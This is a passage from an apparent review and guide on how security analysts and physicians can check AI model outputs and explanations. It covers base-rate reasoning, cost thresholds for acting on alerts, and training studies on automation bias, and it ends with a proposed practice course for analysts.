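Someone who reads SHAP well doesn't subtract B's 0.30 from the login model's output or argue over small differences in the scores. In 95 judgements, the participant and the model were both right before the participant saw LIME scores. In six of these, the participant then switched to a wrong answer, usually after objecting to a detail such as the exact weight of one feature. Nobody switched to a wrong answer in the 88 equivalent judgements where participants saw similar cases instead of LIME scores.

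Checking the explanation against the raw data means opening the record and finding the highlighted facts in it. *PROVEX* (2025), which presents a system for explaining intrusion alerts, gives the example of an alert in which a web server started a command shell for the first time and the shell then read a file of user accounts. A careful analyst would search the logs for earlier cases of the server starting a shell and check whether an administrator was working on the machine. The analyst might also know that ordinary programs often read that file to look up user names, so the second fact means little without the first. A careless analyst would read only the highlights, as one of Chen and colleagues' participants described doing with the coloured words in a biography.

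Missing evidence is harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to it. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, recorded five junior analysts during 400 investigations at a commercial security centre. The analysts nearly always looked at the context of the affected machine, but considered related or earlier alerts in only 48% of investigations. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, they gave a "404" (page not found) response as a direct reason for dismissal. This shortcut was sensible for those alerts, but would be dangerous if the same machine had also made a successful connection.

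Software can suggest what to look for. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that learns which information analysts request for each kind of alert and suggests it for new ones. Thirteen people who were not security analysts were 21% more accurate and took 24% less time when they used it. But the assistant had learned from simulated analysts, and the researchers had removed all network addresses from the data, so it could not have suggested looking up 192.168.3.45.

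People who know the limits of their own judgement can tell when to rely on other evidence. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who did worst alone scored 44%, compared with 53% with LIME and 70% with similar cases. Some of this improvement was probably luck, because people who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next, but that can't easily explain why they did so much better with similar cases than with LIME. Participants also didn't reliably know which format helped them, since 7 of the 11 who preferred LIME had done better with similar cases. An analyst's own record of overrides, sorted by type of alert, is a better guide than a feeling of confidence.

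### A procedure in six steps

The steps below put these skills in order. They combine findings from separate studies, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Form an expectation. Read the raw alert before the verdict and the explanation, and decide what probably happened. In the timed puzzles, deciding first reduced over-reliance. It can also encourage the search for confirmation that Naiseh and colleagues saw, so the analyst should name one fact that would count against the guess.

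2. Check the input. Look for missing fields, a wrong clock or test traffic, and ask whether the model's training data included this kind of machine. Rajhans recommends that the screen warn analysts when it did not. If the input fails this check, set the score and the explanation aside and investigate the alert by hand.

3. Read the confidence score against the base rate. Find out how often past outputs of this kind, with a similar score, were right. A score of 0.90 may mean a 1% chance of an attack.

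4. Compare the highlighted evidence with the raw data. Confirm that the facts are there, then ask whether a harmless event would have produced them too.

5. Ask what would change the answer. A counterfactual explanation covers only the model's answer, so the analyst also has to ask what would change their own, and look for that.

6. Accept, reject or escalate, depending on the chance that the output is right and the cost of each mistake.

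The closest thing to a test of this sequence is an experiment in *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023). Senior analysts drew up 13 checks in four stages: whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, what the affected machine normally does, and whether an attack took place and succeeded. Five junior analysts learned the process and filled in a worksheet for every alert, while five others worked as usual. Fixed rules generated the alerts, which came without model explanations.

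| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that needed escalation, correctly judged | 88.6% | 65.9% |
| Other alerts, correctly judged | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| All graded alerts, correctly judged | 92% | 82% |

The process seems to have helped analysts recognise attacks without making them escalate more harmless alerts. But the researchers put the first five recruits in one group and the next five in the other, instead of assigning them at random. Two of the five analysts without the process recognised half or fewer of the attack alerts they judged, so the gap could be partly due to who happened to join the centre that term. The group with the process also received extra training, so we can't separate the effect of the checks from that of being taught them.

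Rajhans's experiment gives some support for the fifth step. Participants classified 78% of simulated alerts correctly with counterfactuals, 71% with short written reasons and 65% with only a confidence bar. Counterfactuals took 21 seconds per alert, about four seconds longer than written reasons, and participants rated them the most demanding format. A confidence bar with optional written reasons did at least as well, at 82% in 19 seconds, so analysts may not need sliders to get the benefit. Ndichu and colleagues favour counterfactuals for security work because these explanations suggest what to investigate next.

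### When acting pays

Suppose the analyst can either disconnect a machine or close the alert, and a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a needless shutdown. Let p be the chance of an attack, and count a needless shutdown as a cost of 1. Closing the alert then costs 50p on average, and shutting the machine down costs 1 − p. Shutting down is cheaper when

50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%

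If a missed attack cost only five times as much, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. Managers should set this ratio in advance, because an analyst on a night shift can't work out what an hour without the payroll server would cost the company.

An explanation matters to this decision only if it can move the estimate across the threshold. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30%, and the explanation could only lower it to 10% or raise it to 60%, the analyst should shut the machine down either way, because both figures are above the threshold. This follows from Guo and colleagues' approach, which values an explanation by how much it can improve a particular decision. Two weak pieces of evidence might together move the estimate across the threshold, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss each of them separately.

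Escalation adds a third choice. A doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test faces a similar problem. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds between which testing is the best choice. Suppose escalating an alert costs a tenth as much as a needless shutdown and always produces the right answer, but takes so long that one attack in ten does its full damage first. Escalating then costs 0.1 + 5p on average.

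| Chance of an attack | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Close the alert |
| 0.2% to 15% | Escalate |
| Above 15% | Shut the machine down |

If nobody is available to take the alert, the single threshold of 2% applies again.

### The login at 10:41

The analyst guesses from the raw log line that a scanner is responsible, and notes that a successful login from the same address soon afterwards would be evidence against this. The record is complete, and the model was trained on servers of this type.

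The model's score is 0.90. Suppose the centre has 10,000 past alerts of this kind with scores close to 0.90, and 100 of them were attacks. The chance of an attack is therefore 1%. If the analyst had to stop here, they should escalate the alert, or close it if nobody could take it.

SHAP gives 0.50 to the unrecognised name and 0.30 to the rare address. Both facts match the log, but a scanner would produce them too. The model has already used both to reach its score, so an analyst who raised the estimate because of them would be counting them twice.

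The pattern of the scores could still carry some information. Suppose these two features ranked highest in 95 of the 100 attacks and 8,910 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. Seeing them at the top would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 1.05%, while seeing anything else there would lower it to 0.5%. Neither change crosses a threshold, so reading the explanation can't change what the analyst should do.

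The analyst then asks what would change the answer and looks up the address in the inventory. Suppose the past alerts divide like this:

| Inventory entry | Attacks | Harmless | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | 5 | 5,940 | 0.08% |
| Any other machine | 95 | 3,960 | 2.3% |

The entry is "vulnerability scanner", and no successful login followed, so the analyst closes the alert. Because 2.3% is above the 2% threshold, the analyst would escalate the alert for any other machine, or disconnect that machine if nobody could take the alert.

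### Ten seconds, two minutes and twenty minutes

Few analysts can do all this for every alert. The senior analysts who worked with Kersten, Mulders and colleagues estimated that an average alert would take ten minutes. The table lists suggestions for what to keep when there is less time and what to add when there is more.

| Step | Ten seconds | Two minutes | Twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an expectation | Guess from the raw alert | Record the guess and one fact that would count against it | Write down at least one rival account |
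| Check the input | Notice warnings on the screen | Check for missing fields and known weak spots of the model | Also check what the sensor could and couldn't see |
| Read confidence against the base rate | Use the centre's default action | Look at past results for this kind of alert | Also check that the past alerts resemble this one |
| Compare the evidence with the raw data | Skip | Check the top one or two facts | Check every highlighted fact and the related logs |
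| Ask what would change the answer | Skip | Make the single most useful lookup | Make several, and ask whether an intruder could have faked the result |
| Accept, reject or escalate | Follow the default, or escalate if something looks wrong | Compare the estimate with the thresholds | Do the same, and write down the reasons |

Ten seconds is too short to judge an explanation. Rajhans's participants spent about seven seconds on the counterfactual panel alone. So the centre has to work out a default for each kind of alert beforehand, based on the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. For the login, the default would be to escalate. If the software can show the inventory entry beside the address, the analyst can still do the most valuable check in that time.

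When an analyst has two minutes, choosing the right lookup matters more than the order of the steps. In the four-stage process that Kersten, Mulders and colleagues tested, analysts rule out known scanners only in the last stage. An analyst with two minutes should rule them out as soon as an internal address appears.

Twenty minutes makes sense for an escalated alert, but not for a routine one. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues later built the four stages into a checklist beside the alert, and four new analysts used it in 36 investigations. The analysts looked at related or earlier alerts in 89% of the investigations, and they needed fewer actions to investigate real attacks. With some harmless alerts, though, they kept looking after they had enough evidence to close them. The study didn't report whether the checklist made their decisions more accurate.

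### When the procedure gives the wrong answer

Suppose an intruder has taken control of the scanner and is using it to guess passwords. The log line, the model's score and the SHAP scores are the same as before. The inventory correctly lists 192.168.3.45 as the scanner. An analyst who follows the two-minute version closes the alert and misses the attack.

On the figures above, this is one of the 5 attacks among 5,945 alerts from the scanner. Closing such an alert does an average harm equal to about 0.04 needless shutdowns, while escalating it does harm equal to slightly more than 0.1. Closing them all is therefore the less harmful policy, although it is wrong in this case. With twenty minutes, the analyst could have opened the scanner's job list and seen that no scan was scheduled for 10:41. If a centre showed the schedule next to the inventory entry, an analyst could get most of this benefit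 in two minutes.

The figure of 5 may rise, because an intruder who learns that the centre closes alerts from the scanner has a good reason to attack from there. If it rose to 15, the chance of an attack would be 0.25%, and escalating would become the better choice. The centre would not notice the change from its closed alerts unless someone regularly reopened a sample and investigated each one in full.

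## What training has and has not improved

Nobody has tested a course in the six-step procedure, but researchers have tried lessons on parts of it, ranging from a page of guidelines to 20 hours of classes. Lessons about the task have made people's decisions a little more accurate, while those about the model have raised quiz scores, with little evidence of better decisions.

### How AI works in general

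Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, tested a general lesson on how the AI worked in an online game with 410 players. On a virtual mushroom hunt, players had to pick only edible mushrooms, with help from an app that classified pictures of them. Some players received the lesson, some saw explanations of the app's classifications, some got both and the rest got neither.

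The explanations improved performance, but the lesson had no detectable effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment would probably have detected a benefit big enough to lift the average player past 61% of those without the lesson, but it could have missed a smaller one. Players who already knew more about AI or about mushrooms did no better. The mushroom result is surprising, but it may only mean that few players knew enough to identify a species from a picture.

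A lesson on how AI works may only make people trust every output a little more or a little less, because it doesn't show them whether a mushroom-identification app is wrong about a particular mushroom. If a model is usually right, a general warning that makes people reject more of its outputs, right and wrong alike, lowers their accuracy.

Warning people about particular kinds of case is more likely to help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin taught people, in one brief session, that a model may perform differently on different data. The session reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. In 2022, Chiang and Yin tested machine-learning literacy lessons on lay people and concluded that suitably designed tutorials can help some people rely on models more appropriately.

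People who can understand a warning may still not act on it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed wrong recommendations although they could usually do the task correctly alone. The screen showed that the system had very little confidence in those recommendations, and the participants had the expertise to understand this. However, they rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. The study used online scenarios with no real consequences, and the researchers couldn't be sure that everyone was paying attention.

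Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. The students who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did, as did those who improved. The students who got worse therefore seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped.

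### The patterns a model uses

A lesson can instead teach the cues that one particular model uses. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by online workers who had only imagined a stay. People are bad at telling the two apart, while a simple model that adds up a weight for each word gets 86% right.

That model counts the word "Chicago" towards "fake". This looks absurd without the explanation that people who imagine a visit tend to name the city, while people who were there mention specific places. Highlighting the word doesn't convey this reasoning, so Lai and colleagues thought people should learn the patterns before they started work.

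Some participants read a list of guidelines drawn from scientific papers. One was that fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones contain more detail about the room's layout. Others worked through ten reviews, guessing whether each was fake before seeing the true answer, the model's answer and the words it was based on, coloured red for fake and green for genuine. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the ten reviews, including one that repeated patterns at intervals, as in flashcard study.

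After training, participants judged new reviews without help and got about 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did better with every kind of tutorial than with no training, and the difference was statistically significant for two kinds. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so a plain list of guidelines may work about as well as carefully chosen examples, at least for this task.

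Help during the task was more effective. People who had it scored above 70%, though this was not clearly better than the best result from an earlier experiment that offered help without a tutorial. The tutorials' main benefit was that people could do about as well with only the coloured words as with more direct help from the model.

Lai and colleagues also used a more complex neural network, which was 91% accurate, to teach people. People learned less from it than from the simple model, even though the simple model made more mistakes. A centre might therefore have to choose between the model that classifies alerts best and the one its analysts learn the most from.

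These gains in accuracy don't show that training made people better at checking a model. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 alerts, and an analyst working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the model is. The analyst could reach 90% accuracy by accepting every model output without checking any of them.

| Analyst working alone | Correct where the model is right | Correct where the model is wrong | Total correct |
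|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the model's patterns | 675 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| After learning them | 810 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 85% |

In this invented example, training makes the analyst ten points more accurate, but the analyst now disagrees with only 40 of the model's 100 mistakes, down from 75, because they have learned to follow the model's patterns. Lai and colleagues hoped instead that people who saw a model's patterns would notice the silly ones and correct for them. Overall accuracy could rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell the two effects apart.

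### Where a model fails

In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, the most useful skill was knowing where the model failed. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag proposed a way to teach this skill in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022). The learner works through a small set of examples with the model's help and forms their own rules about when to rely on it. The method chooses examples on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar example they remember. For the login alerts, a set might include a scanner that the model mistook for an intruder and a laptop that it judged correctly.

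Mozannar and colleagues tried the method on online workers who answered questions with a model's help. Those who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better, but they may have been better at the task anyway.

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues taught 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals about a system that finds nodules in lung scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. Most were radiologists, and three were still in training. The physicians studied three scans that showed an obvious cancer, some false alarms and some nodules the system had missed. Half the physicians also answered four questions about the system's abilities and received feedback.

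The physicians' average score on an 11-question quiz about what the system could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. Both versions of the tutorial produced significant gains, and the version that included questions with feedback had no measurable advantage. Scores didn't change significantly after the physicians had used the system on seven more scans.

Participants assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the system's output. They gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments alone and 100 of 140 with the system. They changed their advice only 12 times, seven times from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Because every participant had taken a tutorial, it is unknown whether the tutorial improved their decisions, and the six extra correct answers may have come entirely from the system.

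The physicians' decisions didn't differ significantly between the two versions of the tutorial. Ewals and colleagues had planned the study to detect a very large difference, such as one group using the system's recommendations 30% of the time and the other 10%, so they could have missed a smaller but useful difference.

After seeing the output, the physicians also became more confident in the nodules they had found, with confidence rising 75 of the 82 times it changed. They mostly added nodules and raised their estimates of the chance of cancer, although the system was right only 25% to 38% of the time when it called a nodule malignant, depending on its stated confidence. A quiz score of 8.6 doesn't show whether they had learned to account for how often those calls were wrong.

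Half the physicians also saw a list of features for each nodule, such as its size and the shape of its edge. Their trust in the system fell as they used it, because some of them noticed that similar nodules had received different probabilities. Their suspicion was justified, since two expert radiologists had written the lists by hand, although the participants believed the model had produced them. These physicians had no lesson on faithfulness, but by comparing cases they found an inconsistency that no single explanation would have revealed.

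### Recognising one's own mistakes

People who overrate their own ability may reject good advice. A study by He and colleagues tested a short tutorial meant to correct such overestimation, using 249 online participants and multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered six questions, giving one answer before seeing an AI system's advice and a final answer afterward. The system was right on four of the six. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right.

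Participants then answered four more questions, and the system gave misleading advice on two of them. Half the participants answered as before. The others took the tutorial, which gave the right answer each time and explained any mistakes. Everyone then answered another six questions.

The tutorial seemed to help people who had overestimated their first score and to harm people who had underestimated it.

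| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched to the system's right answer after a wrong first answer | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept a right first answer when the system was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The declines among the underestimators were statistically significant. None of the gains among the overestimators met the study's strict threshold, though two came fairly close. To explain the declines, He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators discovered how well they had done, saw the system make mistakes and began to think they were better than it. But they agreed with its advice about as often afterwards (70%) as before (68%), which doesn't fit that account very well.

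Luck is a simpler explanation for much of the table. The researchers grouped people by their results on the first six questions, then used those same results as the "before" scores. Someone who makes several lucky guesses will often score higher than they expected and be classed as an underestimator. On the next six questions, they will probably be less lucky and do worse. Overestimators will tend to improve because many of them were unlucky on the first six.

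With only six questions, luck can change a score a lot. The average participant got 57% right, and luck typically moves the score of someone with that ability by about 20 percentage points up or down. The before-and-after tests can't separate luck from the tutorial's effect, because they don't compare the underestimators with similar people who skipped the tutorial.

The same problem affects the evidence that the tutorial improved self-knowledge. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The researchers had left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error among the rest would probably have fallen even without the tutorial.

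He and colleagues also attribute 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy to better self-assessment. They measured self-assessment by subtracting the number of right answers from the person's estimate of that number, so an overestimator who gets more answers right automatically appears better at self-assessment. The two measures would be correlated even if nobody had learned to judge their own performance better.

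Overall, the people who had misjudged themselves showed no significant change in reliance or accuracy after the tutorial. The study gives a reason to watch for harm to people who lack confidence, but it doesn't establish that the tutorial caused any.

### Looking for faults in explanations

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) came closer to the skill that operators need. Its 234 participants judged hotel reviews, again answering first on their own and then giving a final answer after seeing a model's prediction. LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction. Participants judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the model was right on eight in each set.

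Between the two rounds, 177 of the participants did a "debugging" exercise on eight other reviews. They changed the colour of any highlighted word that seemed wrong and said whether they thought the model's verdict was correct. After each review, they saw whether the verdict was right and which words they should have changed. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

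| People who did the debugging exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The trained participants followed the model less often but did not get better at recognising its mistakes. The drop was largest among people who saw the model's worst outputs first. They switched to its correct answers 43% of the time before the exercise and 29% after, and He et al. think a bad first impression made them less willing to follow the model.

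The exercise may not have caused all of this. The changes did not differ significantly across the groups, including the one without training. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so people may have been tired by the second round. It is safer to conclude that the exercise didn't help than that it did harm.

The training exercise may have failed because of its design. The model was wrong on half of the training reviews but on only a fifth of the others, so the exercise made it look much less reliable than it was. Participants already underrated the model, estimating that it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight.

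The exercise also taught people to judge plausibility instead of faithfulness. The researchers made the answer key by recolouring LIME's highlights to match a set of guidelines about fake reviews. In one piece of feedback, they told participants that the word "Hotel" should have been neutral, although the highlight marked it as a sign of a fake. If the model did treat the word that way, the feedback taught people to call a faithful explanation wrong.

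Judging plausibility can still be useful if wrong verdicts tend to come with worse explanations. In this exercise, the researchers paired helpful and unhelpful explanations equally often with right and wrong verdicts to show that explanations are not always informative. A participant who learned to recognise every unhelpful explanation would therefore have learned nothing from the eight examples about when to reject the model's verdict.

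### Twenty hours of training

The longest course in these studies, at 20 hours, taught physicians in Pakistan what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed it. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

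Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the next steps.

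Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses also scored lower with the planted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

The average understates the harm in the three cases that contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians avoided the errors because they never saw them.

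The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone in the trial had taken the course. These physicians lost 14 points on average across the six cases. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. They might even have lost less than 14, if the course made the trained physicians too comfortable with ChatGPT.

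A trial could settle this by adding two groups of untrained physicians, one given sound advice and the other flawed advice. If its measurements were as precise as those of Qazi and colleagues, about 60 physicians in total would give it a good chance of detecting a large benefit from training, such as halving a 28-point loss. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as reducing the loss from 21 points to 14, would take about 240.

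In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information. A physician who reads a false statement in a colleague's notes may also make a worse diagnosis, but that wouldn't be called automation bias. The objection is good because no group in the trial received the same errors from a human source, so the trial can't show that the physicians were especially inclined to believe a machine.

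The 14-point loss is a real problem for hospitals whatever its cause, but the cause affects what they should expect from training. If people treat ChatGPT's errors like any other false statement, knowing how language models work may be less useful than the habit of checking claims against the patient's record.

The trial also compared bad advice only with good advice, so it does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. In another trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The difference is large, and even advice with some errors may leave physicians better off than no advice.

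Both groups in that trial had received the training, so the result shows only the value of access to the model. It is not evidence of a critical need for AI education, although the trial's summary presents it that way. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so trained people can evidently fail to take good advice as well as accept bad advice.

On-screen information about how reliable a recommendation is can help people who have already had training. In a 2026 trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. For half the physicians, the screen also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*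 reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so they gave the physicians a second opinion on which cases were doubtful. This probably mattered more than the benchmark figure, which was the same for every case, but the trial tested the two together and so could not separate their effects. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's natural mistakes, especially mistakes they would make themselves. If so, the benefit would be smaller in ordinary use.

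### Few professionals, explanations or deadlines

| Study | People who took part | What the lesson covered | Was there a group without the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leichtmann and colleagues | Online players | How the AI worked | Yes |
| Hayden and colleagues | Medical students | What AI can and can't do | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Online workers | The model's patterns | Yes |
| Ewals and colleagues | Radiologists and similar physicians | The system's strengths and failures | No |
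| *Knowing About Knowing* | Online workers | The learner's own mistakes | Yes |
| *To Err Is AI!* | Online workers | Faults in explanations and verdicts | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | Physicians | Using and evaluating language models | No |

Every study in the table with an untrained comparison group recruited its participants online. Both studies of practising physicians trained all their participants, so neither can show what effect the training had. Only two studies, Lai and colleagues' and the debugging exercise, based their lessons on explanations of single outputs, and both used hotel reviews.

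Few studies set time limits, and those limits were generous. Physicians in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes, an average of 12.5 per case. They probably felt little pressure, because physicians in the other trial of trained doctors had the same 75 minutes for up to six cases and used only about ten minutes for each. Some studies even made people slow down, whereas a security analyst with two minutes per alert has to work quickly. Lai and colleagues kept readers on the guidelines for at least 30 seconds, and the logic-question study blocked answers for the first 30 seconds.

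Two studies of security analysts come closer to real working conditions. In one, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues taught junior analysts a four-stage process. This produced the best result of any training of professionals described here, but the training covered how to investigate alerts, which came without model explanations.

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues trained analysts to use explanations in a pilot of a SHAP display. The analysts had a real queue of alerts, but the researchers had no untrained team for comparison. They recorded which explanations the analysts opened but not whether their decisions improved.

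## Designing the course

Without a tested course, a designer has to build one from research on its parts. Of these parts, practice on cases where the system fails has the best evidence, but researchers tested it on older automation, long before operators used SHAP scores.

### Trainees who met failures in practice

In a series of experiments in Berlin, engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. Students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click on each reading to see it.

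Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had a decision aid give some trainees a few false diagnoses during practice and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Those who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but it is unclear whether they made fewer errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to show whether practice with failures had reduced the number. In a 2006 report on what looks like the same experiment, trainees who had met false diagnoses watched the spacecraft no more closely than the others while no alarm was showing.

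*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on training with a diagnostic aid that sometimes missed faults. All 23 students included in the results were told that the aid could fail. About half of them also saw it miss two of the ten faults in practice. In the test, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Met missed faults in practice | Only warned |
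|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warned group caught up after a single real miss, but in a control room that miss would be an undetected fault. Practice with silent failures did not reduce the other error, accepting a wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of both groups still made. Each group had only around ten people, so only the large differences in these percentages mean much.

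A security course needs examples of each way the model can fail: a harmless event labelled an attack, an attack labelled harmless, and an attack that raises no alert. Trainees can only practise the last kind on raw logs, because the model produces no output to judge.

Training can reduce automation bias, although the abstract of a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training or instructions cannot prevent it. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported on 88 students, half of whom received a false diagnosis from an automated aid at the start of their session. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The difference is only seven people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

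### Starting from known failures

Before choosing cases, the designer needs a list of the model's mistakes, grouped by cause. Past overrides, reopened alerts and incident reports are the obvious sources. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems, and concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Only four of the 18 described themselves as end-users, so the finding may apply better to developers than to analysts on shift.

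A cognitive tutorial turns such a list into lessons that aim to give people a good mental model of a system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Mueller, Hoffman, Klein and others, such a model includes the system's limits and the conditions under which it stops working. In *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), a thesis that Mueller supervised, Linja built tutorials with three parts: a card stating a rule about the system, practice examples with feedback, and a test. Four studies used a classifier of handwritten digits, and the fifth used Tesla's self-driving software. For the Tesla study, Linja sorted problems that drivers had reported on social media, which is a cheap way to find failures that a vendor doesn't advertise.

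A card for the login model might read: "An unrecognised user name from a rare internal address often means a vulnerability scanner. Check the inventory." Linja argues for rules because examples alone tie people to particular cases, while a rule they can put into words carries over to new ones. The studies measured how well people predicted what the system would do. An analyst needs that skill, but also has to decide what to do when they predict that the system will probably be wrong.

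### Forty cases

Practice cases should cover all four combinations of right or wrong output and informative or misleading explanation. An explanation is informative if following it up in the raw data leads towards the truth about the output. It is misleading if it makes a right output look wrong or a wrong one look right, which even a perfectly faithful explanation can do. With ten cases of each combination, the set has 40.

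| Output | Explanation | Example | What the trainee should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Informative | The model flags an attack and highlights 300 failed logins followed by a success. The log confirms both. | Confirm the highlighted facts, accept the output and move on |
| Right | Misleading | The model flags a real intruder, but the source port gets the highest score. | An odd explanation is a reason to look at the evidence, and too little to reject the output |
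| Wrong | Informative | The model flags an attack because it doesn't recognise the user name. The staff directory shows that the user joined that morning. | A highlighted fact is a lead, and following it can expose a mistake |
| Wrong | Misleading | In the login at 10:41, the name and address fit an attack, but the machine is the scanner. | Look for evidence that the explanation leaves out |

In all these examples, the model labelled an alert as an attack. In the full set, half the outputs of each kind should be "harmless" labels, or trainees will learn that the model's only mistakes are false alarms.

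Crossing the factors makes shortcuts fail, so trainees can score well only by checking the record. A trainee who accepts every output gets 20 of the 40 right, and so does one who calls every alert an attack. A trainee who accepts an output whenever its explanation looks sensible does no better, because they misjudge all the right outputs with odd explanations and all the wrong ones with convincing explanations.

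A debugging exercise by He and colleagues used a similar mix without success, but its answer key was about highlighted words. The feedback in this course instead shows the log line or inventory entry that settles the case. This is a reason to expect a better result, though nobody has tested it.

### Three sessions

The sessions below start slowly and end at working speed. The times are guesses that a centre should adjust after a trial run.

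| Session | Cases | Time per case | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, four of each kind | No limit; about 8 minutes | 2 minutes after each | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 2 | 12, three of each kind | 5 minutes | 2 minutes after each | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 3 | 12, three of each kind | 2 minutes | 1 minute after each | 36 minutes |
| 3, continued | 40 ordinary outputs | 2 minutes | At the end | 1 hour 20 minutes |

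Trainees start without a time limit because people who practise under one may keep hurrying after it is removed, as participants in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment seem to have done. Trainees are also unlikely to find the right lookup in two minutes if they have never found it without a limit. Later sessions teach them which checks to skip. With two minutes, a trainee should make the single most useful check, and the instructor should mark the decision against what an analyst could have learned in that time. For example, closing an alert from a hijacked scanner should count as a reasonable decision.

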